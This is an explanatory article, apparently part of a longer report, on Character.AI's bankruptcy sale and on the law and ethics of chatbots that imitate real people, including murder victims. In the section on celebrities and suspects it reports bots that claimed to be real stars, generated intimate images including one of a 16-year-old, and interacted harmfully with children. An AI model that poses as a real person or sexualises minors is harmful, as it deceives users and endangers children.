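On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case. They asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale, and warned that the limits on under-18s were voluntary and incomplete and that a new owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The release mentions celebrity personas when it describes the service, but the protections it lists are for users and their data. The next objection, in late November, also sought to protect users and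 their data. In it, 42 attorneys general asked the court to stop the company from auctioning private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in Delaware on 13 November with backing from the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for the platform itself. It had first signed a contract to buy the platform for $10 million. Under that contract, it would have no liability for users' earlier interactions with the service and made no commitments on safety after the sale, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). After the auction, it agreed to pay over $32 million. Character.AI now says the buyer is committed to its existing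 safety standards, but this is a weaker assurance than a contract term.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that existing users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories after the site is sold. That should include any remaining bots that adults made of murder victims and mass killers, unless someone deletes them first. Under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer, but the company did not explain whether their public characters would disappear too. A judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

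## What law and ethics say about imitating a real person

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* on 8 November 2024. The letter was partly a response to the bots of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, which Ofcom had learned of about a week earlier.

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates user-to-user services, the sites and apps where users can encounter content made or shared by other users. Users can publish characters on Character.AI for others to use, much as they might post a video. Ofcom therefore classed any site where users publish chatbots for others as a user-to-user service, and the bots' output as user-generated content. It expressly included bots that mimic real people.

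Ofcom's reading of the Act is easiest to accept for a character's name, photograph and greeting, because a user supplied them. It is harder to accept for the replies, which the company's model generates and only the person chatting sees. But the Act also covers content that a user generates with an automated tool, and making a character arguably fits that description. Ofcom's letter does not bind the courts, which could read the Act more narrowly.

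Even if Ofcom is right, a bot of a dead person is not automatically unlawful. The company has to assess the risks to its users, take proportionate steps to reduce them and give people an easy way to report content. Its duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, and imitating a dead person is not in itself a crime in Britain. A Molly Russell bot that urged a user to commit suicide could be illegal, because encouraging suicide is an offence, but a bot that chatted politely about Molly's school days would probably be legal, even if it distressed her family.

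According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its user, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Someone could set up much the same Molly Russell persona in such an app, and Ofcom would have no power over it. In February 2026 Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI over its standalone Grok app, although it continued to investigate the social network X. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, attributed the difference to this limit on the Act's coverage.

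The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, lets ministers close part of the gap by extending the Online Safety Act's duties to any internet service that can generate AI content. They must report on progress by 31 December 2026 unless they put draft regulations before Parliament first. But the power covers only illegal content and the use of AI in certain serious offences. As the law firm Stephenson Harwood noted in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), that leaves out output that is dangerous but legal. It also leaves out a bot that is merely hurtful to a family.

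The government also plans new rules for children's use of chatbots. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), ministers promised to keep under-18s off chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and to stop other chatbots from offering children sexual role-play. MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) describes a further rule requiring breaks. Critics cited by the law firm CMS think the ban on sexualised chatbots may miss general companion apps where users create the characters. The restriction on sexual role-play should cover some of those apps, and probably bots like "Bestie Epstein". Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), in November.

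### What a living person could claim

The bot of Brianna Ghey's mother, Esther, gives her legal options that her daughter's bot does not, because she is alive.

To sue for defamation in England, a person imitated by a bot would need a false statement that had seriously harmed their reputation or was likely to. The use of their name alone would not be enough. A suspect who denied a killing would have a much stronger case if a bot in their name confessed to it, but the company could reply that nobody takes a chatbot's role-play as fact. A similar argument helped OpenAI in May 2025, when a Georgia court rejected a claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors, and partly on the journalist who received the text soon realising it was wrong. Character.AI reminded its users that everything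 characters said was made up, but that defence is weaker for bots like those of Luigi Mangione, which mixed his real writings with invented ones.

Data protection law probably protects a private person in Britain better. It covers information about any identifiable living person, including a name or a photograph, even if the information is neither false nor insulting. Ghey could ask the company to erase the information about her, and it would have to respond even if the bot had no voice and never generated a harmful sentence. However, the law has exemptions for journalism, art and literature that a bot's maker might try to use.

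In many US states, a living person can also rely on the right of publicity, which controls commercial use of a name, image or voice. This right helps celebrities most, since they can show what a licence would have cost. England has no such general right, so a celebrity there usually has to show that the public would wrongly believe she had endorsed the product.

### What Jennifer Crecente's father could claim

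Most of these claims end at death. British data-protection law covers only the living, and English law does not recognise defamation of the dead. The Texas libel statute mentions statements that "blacken the memory of the dead", but the Texas Supreme Court ruled in *Renfro Drug Co. v. Lawson* (1942) that relatives cannot sue on that ground. Drew Crecente, whose daughter Jennifer was killed in Texas, therefore could not rely on it. The false biography on Jennifer's page would have been a poor basis for a claim in any case, because calling someone a video game journalist does not damage their reputation.

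Texas also has a right of publicity that lasts 50 years after death and can pass to the dead person's parents. It covers names as well as photographs, so a text-only bot could infringe it. However, chapter 26 of the state's Property Code protects only people whose name or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it afterwards. A famous singer's heirs would therefore meet this requirement more easily than Jennifer's family, even if they were far less upset. Jennifer was a high-school student, and her name almost certainly had no commercial value in 2006. Her father could argue that it has gained some since, because he runs a charity under it, but a court might well decide that a name used to prevent dating violence isn't a commercial asset.

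Crecente could instead sue over the distress itself, but Megan Garcia's claim of this kind against Character.AI failed. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, reported that the judge found the company's conduct wasn't outrageous enough and was directed at Garcia's son, Sewell, rather than at her. Nothing suggests that the maker of Jennifer's page was targeting her father, and the company didn't know the page existed.

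A copyright claim might have got the yearbook photograph taken down, but the photographer often owns the copyright in a school portrait, so Crecente may not have been able to bring that claim. The company's ban on impersonation was probably a better basis for his demand than Texas law.

### Digital-replica laws

Legislators have responded to AI imitation mainly by regulating realistic voices and pictures. California's AB 1836, passed in 2024, made it unlawful to use an unauthorised digital replica of a dead personality in a film or sound recording, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. The replica must be a highly realistic, computer-generated version of the person's voice or visual likeness. As in Texas, the person's identity must have had commercial value, but California's law also counts value that arises because of the death. A companion law, AB 2602, concerns performers'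 contracts for replicas of themselves.

The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would create a national right without the commercial-value test. Everyone would control realistic replicas of their own voice and appearance, and their heirs would inherit that control for ten years. The heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed recent authorised public use. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, but three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026).

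The bill would help only some of the families. Sewell Setzer died in 2024, so his mother would hold the right until at least 2034, and it would cover a realistic clone of his voice. Jennifer Crecente died more than ten years ago, so her father would have to show authorised public use of her voice or likeness in commerce during the two years before the law's enactment. It is unclear whether her charity would count. Even if he could show such use, the bill would not cover the page he found, because the page consisted of text and an existing photograph. A persona made only of text appears to fall outside both the bill and California's 2024 law, however closely it imitates someone.

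Under the US Senate bill, a platform that hosts users' uploads would have to remove a replica after receiving a valid notice, along with later copies with the same digital fingerprint. A new clip of the same voice would have a different fingerprint, so the family would have to find it and send another notice.

### Who answers for the output

A lawsuit over a bot's profile, which its maker wrote, differs from one over a reply that the company's model generated.

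In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user writes in a character's description that a neighbour is a thief, the neighbour can sue the user but probably not Character.AI. Section 230 is a weaker defence for the bot's replies, because the immunity does not cover a company that helped create the information, even in part. Character.AI could argue that the maker's instructions and the visitor's questions steered the model, which would be more convincing if the character's maker had written a lot.

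The company described the bots as "user-created", which helps a Section 230 defence in the United States but also brings the site under the Online Safety Act in Britain.

Section 230 does not protect platforms from intellectual-property claims, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether claims under a state right of publicity count as such. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled in 2007 that only federal intellectual-property claims count. The Third Circuit ruled in 2021 that state publicity claims can also count, and let a Philadelphia newsreader pursue her claim against Facebook over her photograph. The NO FAKES Act, as introduced in May 2026, would have been treated as an intellectual-property law, so the platform could not have used Section 230 against claims under it. That version would also have let families ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify an anonymous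 bot maker, who may otherwise be impossible to sue.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* could have clarified some of this, but the company's main defences were free speech and the argument that its app was not a product. The judge's summary of them does not mention Section 230. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the characters' words. On 21 May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that the company could assert its users' rights, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. She wrote that the company had compared its characters to people in video games and on social media without explaining what made a language model's words expressive. She also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice after handing a decision to an AI.

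The free-speech group FIRE called this analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman thought it was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech, and said the court should have asked who was speaking. He pointed out that the company had relied on its listeners' rights and so avoided saying whether it published the words, which meant it could still deny being the publisher in a defamation case. He is right that the replies are speech in the ordinary sense. But Barrett's question matters for imitation, because much of the case for tolerating such bots is that a person is using them to express something, and probably nobody chose to have the "George Floyd" bot say he was in witness protection.

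The judge let Garcia pursue product-liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A victim's family might therefore argue that the design was defective because the company never searched for well-known victims' names. It would be harder to argue that the persona itself was a design defect.

Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on any of this. The judge considered a complaint from 2024, before Garcia found the bots imitating her son. That complaint concerned what characters had done to Sewell while he was alive. The ruling left open whether his family could object to strangers using his name, face and voice after his death.

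### Consent and free expression

Jennifer Crecente could not consent to a bot of herself, and philosophers disagree about whether the dead can be wronged. Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that some interests outlive us, such as an interest in our reputation. James Stacey Taylor replied in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012) that the dead no longer exist and so cannot be harmed. Jennifer's page was wrong on either view, because it hurt her father, who is alive.

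If the case against imitating real people rested only on relatives' feelings, a victim with no surviving family would have no protection, and a dictator's children could forbid satire of their father. Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, sued over his portrayal in a *Call of Duty* game, and a California court dismissed the suit in 2014 on free-speech grounds. Novelists and fan-fiction writers also use real people without asking, and pupils may learn something by questioning a simulated Lincoln. If all these uses required permission, a good deal of worthwhile work would never appear.

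Critics of the bots can reply that a novelist chooses every sentence and is responsible for it, whereas a bot keeps generating first-person statements that nobody has read beforehand. Defenders can point out that improvised theatre is also unscripted and that its audience knows what it is watching. Neither reply settles every case, but the free-speech argument is strong for a bot that mocks a president's policies and very weak for Jennifer's page, whose maker had nothing to say about her and may not have known who she was. Requiring permission for bots of private victims would prevent very little satire or historical writing.

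### Celebrities, suspects and disclaimers

Celebrity bots are a harder case, and Character.AI was not the only company to host them. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's apps had hosted dozens of flirtatious bots of stars such as Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson without the stars' permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three. The bots often insisted that they were the real people, and some generated intimate pictures. A bot of Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old actor, produced a shirtless image of him.

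The following month, two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test of Character.AI. Adults using children's accounts chatted with its bots for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. Bots of the actor Timothée Chalamet and the singer Chappell Roan were among those that behaved inappropriately.

Famous people have to accept more commentary than others because the public has a legitimate interest in their public conduct. That is a reason to allow a bot that parodies Swift's interviews, but not one that offers sex in her name. The US Senate bill similarly exempts realistic replicas used for satire, parody or biographical portrayals, unless they are sexually explicit.

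Someone accused of a crime may be just as famous and have much more to lose. News reports about Mangione clearly served a public purpose before his guilty plea, and so could a labelled reconstruction based on court records. A bot that improvised his confession added nothing to either. Platforms could reasonably ban first-person bots of suspects until a verdict or plea, then treat them as they treat other notorious offenders. This rule would not bring back the role-play bots of Adam Lanza, because there are better reasons to remove those, including the feelings of the families whose children he killed.

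Meta allowed celebrity bots if their makers labelled them as parody, though Reuters found some without the label. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, similarly requires a notice when a reasonable person might mistake the bot for a human. Labels can prevent deception, but the one on Jennifer Crecente's page did not help her father, who was never deceived. Lawmakers have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is enough. New York's original 2020 law on digital replicas of dead performers accepted a prominent disclaimer in some productions, whereas the NO FAKES Act, as introduced, ruled out disclaimers as a defence. Ruling them out makes more sense if the wrong is using someone without permission, because a disclaimer does not supply that permission.

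### Bots made by mourners

In August 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, a 17-year-old killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. His parents had commissioned it to campaign for gun control. Many people found the interview distasteful, but the AI version differed from the Character.AI bots of murdered children because Joaquin's parents knew him, chose its purpose, publicly took responsibility for it and could switch it off. A stranger who makes a bot of a dead child doesn't know the child and doesn't have to face the family.

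Still, being bereaved does not give someone the dead person's consent. Joaquin never agreed to argue for a law after his death, even if his parents are probably right about what he would have thought. Mourners can also disagree with one another. When the software entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015, some of his friends found comfort in it and others refused to talk to it. If a bot is private, each mourner can decide whether to talk to it. If it is public, as on Character.AI, those who want to avoid it may come across it anyway, and strangers can say whatever they like to it.
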